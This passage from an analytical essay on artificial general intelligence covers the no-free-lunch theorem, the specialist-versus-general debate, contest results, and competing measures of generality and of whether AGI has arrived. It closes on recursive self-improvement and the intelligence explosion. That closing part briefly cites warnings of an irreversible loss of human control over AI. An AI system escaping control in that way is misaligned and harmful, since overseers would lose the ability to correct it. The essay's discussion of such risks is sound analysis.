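| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Every learner is right in four of the eight cases. Whatever the labels of A and B, two labellings are still possible, and they differ only in C. The learner's answer is right in one and wrong in the other, however much computing power it has.

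The weak point is the assumption that all eight labellings are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because it makes the labels of A and B worthless as evidence about C. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under the theorem's assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

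The result changes if simple patterns are more likely than others. Suppose the two labellings in which A, B and C all match each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six each have a probability of 1/12. Copying B is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the opposite rule is right with probability 1/3.

There are good reasons to think that the real world is like this. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A million 1s in a row have a very short program, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs one about as long as the record itself. Nearly all possible data are of the second kind, and at most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Yet Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets compress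 a great deal, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained computer-vision networks on them. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rate on new cases. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, even before training.

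A preference for simplicity is not enough alone. Lattimore and Hutter call their basic theorem "extremely weak" because it guarantees only that some learner does better than chance, perhaps by very little. They also show how much the choice of training data matters. If the correct answer for each of the 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s is its first digit, a learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that the answer is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. A random half of the strings would almost certainly have revealed the rule. This is one reason to train a general-purpose model on very varied text.

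The theorem establishes that every learner needs some built-in preference, or bias, and that no bias suits every conceivable problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but say that many standard methods leave the user to choose the bias for each application. Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic about a single bias towards simplicity. On either view, one system could be good at most of the tasks people care about, though not necessarily as good at each as a specialist.

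### Whether specialists should be the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that it would not in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They say evolution fitted humans for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and planning, and that people mistake this for generality because they cannot easily see what they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. He is weak compared with a computer, and people call him good at chess only because they compare him with other people.

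The paper's main argument is that a system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and spreading it over infinitely many leaves nothing for each. Goldfeder and colleagues add that natural selection and market competition tend to favour specialists, and that negative transfer worsens the performance of systems that try to do everything. They also cite models that send each input to a subset of their weights, which they interpret as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

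Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they cannot. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill. Goldfeder and colleagues expect world models, which predict the consequences of actions, to be a better route to such a system than predicting tokens. LeCun has a commercial interest in world models. His company AMI Labs, which works on them, has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026).

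LeCun had already made part of the case on a podcast late in 2025, when he called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which has its own commercial interest in general models, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. They could therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk wrote "Demis is right".

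Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because humans have neither. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, which nobody can do. People also lack general intelligence because, even if the brain could in principle learn anything computable, their limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a minute fraction of possible problems.

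Hassabis is right that a mind can be general without being able to do everything, so Carlsen's weakness against computers does not refute him. His argument from Turing machines is much weaker, because a cheap home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument leaves out how much a system can learn from realistic amounts of data in a realistic time, which is what matters.

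The answer that a general learner can handle only a minute fraction of possible tasks is true but weak. Just 300 inputs can be labelled yes or no in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and almost all of those labellings are random noise. A learner could fail on nearly all of them and still handle every problem that anyone wants solved. The proposed adaptable system would also cover only a minute fraction of possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to useful tasks, but many definitions of AGI have a similar limit. Their remaining complaint is that nobody should call such a system "general", so much of the dispute is about a word. They reasonably argue that terminology matters because a field's stated goal affects its research.

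The resource argument has more substance, and it depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that each of 20 tasks needs 100 units of training on shared knowledge, such as language and arithmetic, and 10 units on its own details. Twenty separate specialists would need 20 × 110 = 2,200 units, and one general system would need 100 + 20 × 10 = 300. If the tasks had nothing in common, the general system would save nothing. The argument about infinitely many tasks in effect assumes that tasks have nothing in common, but the success of pretraining suggests that the tasks people care about are closer to the 20 in this example.

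Specialised systems more often have the advantage in running costs. A general system that has learned 20 tasks may use much of its capacity even when performing only one, while a specialised system can be smaller. It may therefore make sense to train a general system first, then build a narrow one for a task that will be repeated a million times.

The paper also claims that errors in token-by-token models grow exponentially with output length. In the simplest version of this claim, each token has a small, independent chance of a fatal mistake. If that chance were one in 1,000, the probability of producing 86,000 tokens without a fatal mistake would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Yet Ficek and colleagues report that GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, used about 86,000 tokens per attempt on hard olympiad problems and earned 66% of the available points. Either fatal mistakes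 are extremely rare or the model often corrects them, and in both cases the simple version is wrong for problems of this kind.

### Specialists and general models on the same tasks

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a good test because its problems are new each year and a computer marks the answers. It has six programming problems worth 100 points each, and contestants can submit up to 50 solutions to each problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi, which was o1 with further training on difficult programming problems and a selection procedure that engineers had designed for the contest. The system generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and submitted the most promising.

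It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3 without an olympiad-specific procedure, and submitted the 50 attempts on which o3 had spent the most computation. These scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI presents this as a win for general training over hand-built methods, and the evidence supports that for the selection procedure. It is weaker evidence against specialisation, because o3 was a later model trained with far more computation than o1. Within the o1 generation, specialising helped a great deal. o1 had a Codeforces rating of 1673, extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. o3, a better general model, later exceeded that rating.

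A specialised system took the lead again in 2026. Ficek and colleagues' Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points on that year's problems during the contest, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. Ultra-CC worked in five rounds, using the marks from each round to guide the next.

| System | Contest | Score out of 600 | Candidate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
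| o1-ioi (specialised) | IOI 2024 | 213 | 10,000 per subtask |
| o3 (general) | IOI 2024 | 395.64 | 1,024 per problem |
| Ultra-CC (specialised) | IOI 2026 | 535.4 | up to 1,800 per problem |

Much of Ultra-CC's strength came from general models. It started as a general-purpose Nemotron model and was trained for the contest on worked solutions written by GLM-5.2. On the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 averaged 66.0% of the points in a single attempt, compared with 59.4% for Ultra-CC. Ultra-CC's advantage came from the repeated rounds. Ficek and colleagues compare results from those rounds only for their own models, so GLM-5.2 might have done even better with the same procedure.

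Neither paper gives a price per problem. OpenAI's figures show that o3 needed at most about a tenth as many attempts as o1-ioi, but each o3 attempt may have cost more. (OpenAI's paper gives the 10,000 candidates as per subtask in one passage and per problem in another.) Ultra-CC's cost can be roughly estimated from the length of its answers and the speed of the chips. Generating 1,800 candidates would take about 57 chip-hours per problem. Reserving the team's peak of 760 chips for both five-hour sessions would come to about 1,270 chip-hours per problem. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the cost would be roughly $300 to $6,000 per problem.

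The smaller Nemotron model shows the economic case for specialising more clearly. It uses 3 billion weights per token, while the large one uses 55 billion. Before specialised training, the small model earned 21.7% of the points on the 2025 problems with a single attempt. Afterwards it earned 48.5%, slightly more than the 45.5% the large model earned before such training. Specialising therefore let the small model match, on this one kind of task, a model that needs roughly 18 times as much computation per token.

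A specialised system probably still beats a general one outright in some domains. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They expect that designers will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but that a system will still benefit from concentrating on them. This is plausible because AlphaFold learned from measured structures, while a general language model learns mostly from text. But the paper doesn't directly compare AlphaFold with a general model or give a cost per protein. Both kinds of evidence exist for chess, where Stockfish is much stronger and far cheaper than the general models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested.

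A general-purpose model that can run these programs does not have to beat them. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems. A person or a model then has to recognise that a question about a disease depends on the shape of a protein, run AlphaFold, and judge whether the predicted shape answers the question. Those steps draw on medicine, programming and statistics, and they change with every question, so a specialist in any one of those fields would not be enough.

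## How generality is measured, and whether today's systems have it

Combining specialist systems requires something with broad competence, and whether current models are broad enough depends partly on how breadth is measured. The main proposals use rewards, learning speed, comparison with skilled adults, psychological tests, and the statistics of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). These measure different things, so the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

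### Reward across every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", later worked out a formal definition with Marcus Hutter. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes the informal version, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

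Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far. An environment μ is a program that receives each action and returns an observation and a reward. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could run and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The score Υ (upsilon) adds up the agent's expected rewards across all environments in E, giving simpler environments more weight.

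Suppose the shortest program for a game in which pressing the left button always earns a reward is 10 bits long, and a game with a more elaborate pattern needs 20. The first game has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second about one in a million. Neither adds much to the score alone, so a high score requires success in a great many environments. A program that can only output chess moves would score almost zero.

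Nobody can compute this score, mainly because nobody can compute K. If a program could calculate K for any string of 0s and 1s, someone could write a second program that uses it to check strings in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million bits. If the two programs together were 50,000 bits long, they would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. The same problem applies to environments because they are programs too. The score also adds up a term for each of infinitely many environments.

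The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a language with chess built in, a chess environment has a very short program. If that saves 20 bits, the weight of chess rises about a millionfold.

A more practical weakness is that the weights don't reflect what people need done. A program simulating a law office would surely need more than 1,000 bits, so its weight would be below 2^−1000. An agent could fail at a simulated version of every human job with almost no effect on its score. The formula also ignores how much computing time the agent uses.

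Any measure of generality requires a choice of tasks and weights. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the claim "this system is general" is undefined, rather than false, unless that choice is stated. In his framework, a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a scoring method, and a budget of time and computing power. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI.

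How worrying that is depends on what "small" means. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of the tasks change, the average moves by at most 0.01, so only a system near the pass mark can lose its status. The result is more worrying if every task changes slightly, as when an examiner rewords all the questions, because a system might then fail tasks that look almost identical to ones it can do.

### Learning new tasks

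Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough data, so Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what its designers built in and how much experience it has had. AlphaZero scores very high on chess skill but much lower on this measure, because it needed 5,000 chips running games in parallel to learn.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure generality with puzzles that are new to the system. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved 24% of a private set of problems that people solve easily.

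The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the earlier coloured-grid puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

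In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on what is on the screen, carries out the model's moves, and controls what stays in the prompt from earlier in the game. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the prompt. These features probably helped so much because a long game produces a lot of text, and a model that loses its notes about the rules has to work them out again. The two scores alone don't establish this explanation.

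The lower score is better for comparing models because it comes from equal conditions. The higher score better shows what OpenAI's whole system can do, provided that the added features would also help with other long tasks. If engineers had tuned those features to these games, they would have done some of the adapting themselves, and the extra points would not count by the standard that Adams and colleagues set for AGI. The 37-point gap is larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score less than two months earlier, so any claim about a model's generality should specify the software around it.

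Even a perfect score would leave a lot unmeasured. The games are short and self-contained, and a player finds out fairly soon whether a move worked, whereas someone learning to run a hospital department may wait months. Developers can also train models on similar games, which is the problem Chollet started from. Keeping the test games private helps but does not prevent such training.

### Performance against breadth

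Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, by Meredith Morris and colleagues, in effect places AI systems on a grid of performance against breadth. Todd tentatively puts GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, in the corner for broad but weak systems. AGI in the usual sense belongs in the corner where performance and breadth are both high.

A system's place on the grid depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Outperforming randomly chosen adults at tax law is not much of an achievement for a model, because people who want help with their taxes look for someone skilled in tax. Morris and colleagues therefore compare systems with people who have the relevant skill. Their tasks exclude physical work but include metacognitive ones, such as planning and judging how likely one's own answer is to be right.

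Todd reports that, by that standard, even the 2025 update of the paper rated current systems as "emerging" rather than "competent" AGI. He agreed in early 2026, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. Those models could do coding tasks lasting several hours at an expert level, but he thought they were worse than almost anyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also did badly at running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat them, and at the video game Pokémon, which children can finish. Some of these examples are probably out of date, since newer models can work for longer without help.

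The breadth axis has only two values, narrow and general. A coding assistant that handles most programming work but no medicine doesn't fit either well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, which can place such a system in between.

But adding levels does not settle how to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from Italian could be one task or two. If an examiner divides "writing" into a hundred kinds of document but counts "looking after a toddler" as one task, language models will look very broad. The grid needs a list of tasks drawn up without a particular system in mind.

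### Ten abilities and their average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

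Each ability breaks down into smaller ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes one point for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The paper describes the tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions, so a person has to judge whether a model can do each task. The lack of fixed questions makes the test harder to train for, but two graders may score the same model differently.

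| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's results show a jagged profile, with very high ability on some tasks and low ability on others that people find easy. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, the ability it would need to recall a grocery list or the ending of a draft that the user showed it the day before. It also scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) and zero out of two for visual reasoning, such as recognising a rotated shape.

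Its ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their ordinary average is 57. The geometric mean, another kind of average, is the tenth root of the scores' product, so it is zero because one of the scores is zero. A system that scored 57 on every ability would get 57 on both measures.

Averaging ability scores in the ordinary way lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because a severe weakness can hold back everything else. He proposes calculating a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to one that penalizes imbalance more than the geometric mean does, and averaging the results. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

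Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number so that one failure doesn't make the whole mean zero, and he gets a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. (He also starts from a total of 58% rather than 57%.) But the result depends on the number he picks. With the scores above, one millionth of full marks gives about 15, and one billionth gives about 8. Fourati points out that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the version of Chollet's benchmark before the game-based one. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated tests can easily be similar by chance.

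Which average is better depends on the work. If a model answers separate questions that each draw on one ability, the ordinary average roughly predicts how many it will get right. If a job lasts a month and needs all ten abilities, a zero in any of them could make the model fail the whole job. Most jobs fall between these two cases.

The geometric mean has problems too. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39%, while its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point. Yet a memory that works 1% of the time would hardly make the model more useful. A person blind from birth would score zero, or close to it, on visual processing, so her geometric mean would also be roughly zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A zero on one ability can therefore rule out some jobs without ruling out general intelligence,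 and no single number can express both facts. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They give the example of a system that totals 90% but has a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage.

Anyone measuring generality must also decide whether workarounds count. Developers make up for the missing memory by putting a lot of text into the prompt, and reduce hallucinations by letting the model search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. A person with a bad memory may still do a job perfectly well by keeping a thorough diary, even though the diary doesn't improve their memory. People can test how far a similar method can take a model.

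In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models from 2026. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 running inside agent software would score higher than GPT-5, particularly on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. Both judgments seem right, but they are not measurements.

The 100% mark is also demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, which is much more than having a degree. The test leaves out physical skills and uses only English examples, and its authors accept that other weightings would be reasonable.

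### One factor or several

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. General intelligence in this sense refers to how scores on different tests correlate, not to how many things someone can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this sense to language models.

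The usual way to measure it is to look for the one weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. That combination is the general factor, and in human tests it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. If every pair among n tests has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If every pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.90, one factor explains 92.5% of the variation in scores. With no correlation at all, one factor still explains 25%, because each test accounts for a quarter of the total variation.

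Krakauer treated models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. He tracked the general factor over time using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by one factor |
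|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 all the developers were making their models larger and training them on more data, so the models improved at everything together. Later the developers' approaches diverged, and some concentrated on models that reason at length before answering.

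The fall to 64% deserves very little weight because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few for a statistical test. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to see how strong a general factor could appear by chance, one factor explained 64% or more about one time in twenty. This would presumably happen more often with four models.

There is better evidence for a smaller fall. When a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, is included, the share falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer's tests show a general factor in both periods but do not test whether the difference between the periods is real. Another possible explanation, besides specialisation, is that once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which lowers the correlations.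 Krakauer notes that such a benchmark is useless for the analysis.

More importantly, the general factor describes variation across a group of models, not the breadth of any one of them. If some pocket calculators were reliable at both addition and multiplication and others were bad at both, one factor would explain all the variation between them, even though none could do anything except arithmetic. Every model could also become broader while the general factor weakened, if each became especially good at something different. Even if Krakauer is right that the factor has declined, this doesn't make current models less general in the sense that matters for AGI.

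### Whether AGI has arrived

Well before the current models were released, people were claiming that AGI had arrived. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but general-purpose. On this view, later models would be better, but those of 2023 were already general.

The version that drew the most attention is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*. It relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, even in another person, so a teacher infers it from how a pupil copes with mathematics, essays and conversation. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to language models.

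Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation, of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. In a March 2025 study, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because very few people manage it. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers. They conclude, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

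They argue largely by rejecting proposed requirements for general intelligence. In their view, it does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes and people have false memories. It does not require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence was not in doubt. Nor does it have to work the way a human brain does.

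Inferring general intelligence from models' performance requires comparing that explanation with its rivals. The main rival is that models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding, which predicts that they would fail on problems unlike anything in that text. The evidence counts against the simple form of this explanation. OpenAI's o3 passed the gold-medal threshold on programming problems written for the 2024 informatics olympiad, and GPT-6 Astra solved most of a set of games without instructions. A third explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the other two: models may have real but uneven abilities that carry over to only some new problems.

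*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. The objection is fair, because their best argument is that models have general intelligence if ordinary individuals do. Most definitions of AGI require something else, such as matching skilled people at most tasks, which a typical individual could not do.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply in Nature and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that the claim confuses success on benchmarks with the flexible competence that AGI originally meant. Developers can train for benchmarks, and judges in a Turing test can be gullible. Marcus and his colleagues cite medical models that gave correct answers even when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models were not using those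 inputs. The same models became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had not seen before, but this did not show that they could reason about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when there was little evidence, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to answer confidently.

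The pigeon example is a good warning against drawing conclusions from one task. It is a weaker argument against a system that does thousands of tasks, because the pigeons' limits would have been obvious as soon as anyone gave them a different task. The finding about news sources is more useful because it identifies a difference that would lead to mistakes in practice. But that is a difference in behaviour, and it was found by testing behaviour, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence.

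Their economic evidence is also limited. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and studies from 2023, which concern much older models, of how much of people's work AI could do. Small productivity gains could also result from firms being slow to adopt a capable system. The reply's list of specific shortcomings is stronger. It includes the lack of lasting goals, trouble with long projects, and dependence on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. The reply predates GPT-6 Astra, so each shortcoming needs rechecking.

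The reply is only partly right about the history. It describes economic definitions of AGI as a later attempt to weaken the term, but Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was about systems that could replace people in industrial and military operations.

GPT-6 Astra restarted the argument over whether today's systems have general intelligence. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and the Spanish-language newspaper Expansión ran an article titled *AGI has arrived*. The Next Web replied with *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus denied that Astra was AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was.

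The score is important evidence about how quickly a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it could not have settled whether Astra has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues held that earlier models already qualified. OpenAI's own definition requires Astra to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and performance on small games is little evidence of that. Applying the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would require testing all ten abilities.

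*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. The claim held under a definition that counts only task performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities or Chollet's learning efficiency. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the details are open to challenge, but the same system can clearly get different verdicts under different definitions.

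Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had complete information about what the models do:

| Disagreement | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do high scores carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Fact | Tests with new problems and reworded old ones |
| Can a model that keeps notes manage a project for weeks? | Fact | Trials on real projects |
| Should the comparison be a typical adult, a well-educated one or a specialist? | Definition | A choice that depends on the purpose |
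| Does having no long-term memory storage rule out AGI? | Definition | Agreement on which abilities are essential |
| Do notes, search and other tools count as part of the system? | Definition | A rule about what to test |
| Does it matter how a model arrives at its answers? | Both | Evidence on whether the difference causes failures, and a view on whether it matters if it doesn't |

Krakauer makes a good case for counting a model's tools when testing it. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Todd's practical conclusion differs from that of people who say the "raw" intelligence already exists and only needs the right software around it. He says that building that software is part of the challenge, and that there is no AGI until someone has done it.

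Current models are far more general than any earlier AI, and better than most people at many mental tasks. The published evidence does not show that they match skilled people at most such tasks, particularly those that take weeks or depend on learning from experience. It is therefore more accurate to say that they do not yet have general intelligence under the more common definitions, though the claim that they do is defensible under the looser standard that Chen and colleagues use.

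For many purposes, whether a system counts as AGI matters less than which abilities it has. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could arrive before or after AGI, including designing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, attacking power grids and other critical infrastructure, and doing all of AI research without human help. A system with uneven abilities could do one of these things and still be unable to remember a short list of items.

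## What could make the arrival of general intelligence sudden

AI systems that could do all AI research without human help might bring general intelligence much sooner than recent trends suggest, because each system would help build a better one. People who call such an arrival "sudden" may mean a jump in capability from one system to the next, continuous but very fast growth, or gradual progress that observers notice late.

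### Jumps, fast growth and late notice

A jump would mean that one system could do far more than its predecessor. The best evidence would be a model scoring far above the trend on many unrelated tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks, gives a rough scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Almost anyone would call a 16-point gain in a single release a jump.

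A leap on one test is much weaker evidence, because pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth improvement look like a jump. If a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one job in 200. At 95% it will finish one in 13, and at 99% about three in five. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 could be a real leap, an effect of the scoring, or some of both.

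With fast continuous growth, intermediate systems still appear, but at shorter and shorter intervals. The evidence would be that whatever researchers measure keeps doubling in less time. Continuous growth can still be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected AI to take off relatively gradually. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

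Gradual progress can also take people by surprise. In that case, the records would show a steady trend that predictions kept missing. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a 2022 debate about GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two others. Alexander expected larger models to get such sums right, and says that Pinker did not. GPT-4 later got them right. The letter illustrates how people can be late to notice gradual progress, but it is poor evidence of how common such mistakes are, because Alexander was picking examples to win an argument.

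Secrecy makes it more likely that the public will learn of general intelligence late. AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so what staff had watched improve steadily for months might look like a sudden jump to outsiders.

### The feedback argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic version of the feedback argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, with each machine designing a better one.

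"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine could design a better successor while the improvements got smaller or took longer to find. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection and add that the process could stall if it needs something the machines cannot supply.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, but later versions start before AI reaches that point. AI research happens mostly on computers and often has quick measures of success, so AI might be able to do it much earlier than most other jobs. Researchers call this use of AI to improve AI recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for anything from slight help with AI research to full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

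Technologies have helped to improve themselves before without causing explosive progress. Engineers, for example, design computer chips with software that runs on computer chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why AI research might be different in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Better chip software still leaves much of the work to people, whereas AI could take over a growing share of AI research. If it took over all of it, every improvement in AI would in effect enlarge the research workforce almost at once.

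Chan and colleagues estimate that this workforce would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold error possible either way. The leading companies employ only thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate is the first figure divided by the second. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it does not address whether there would be enough useful work for 20 million researchers.

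### A simple growth model

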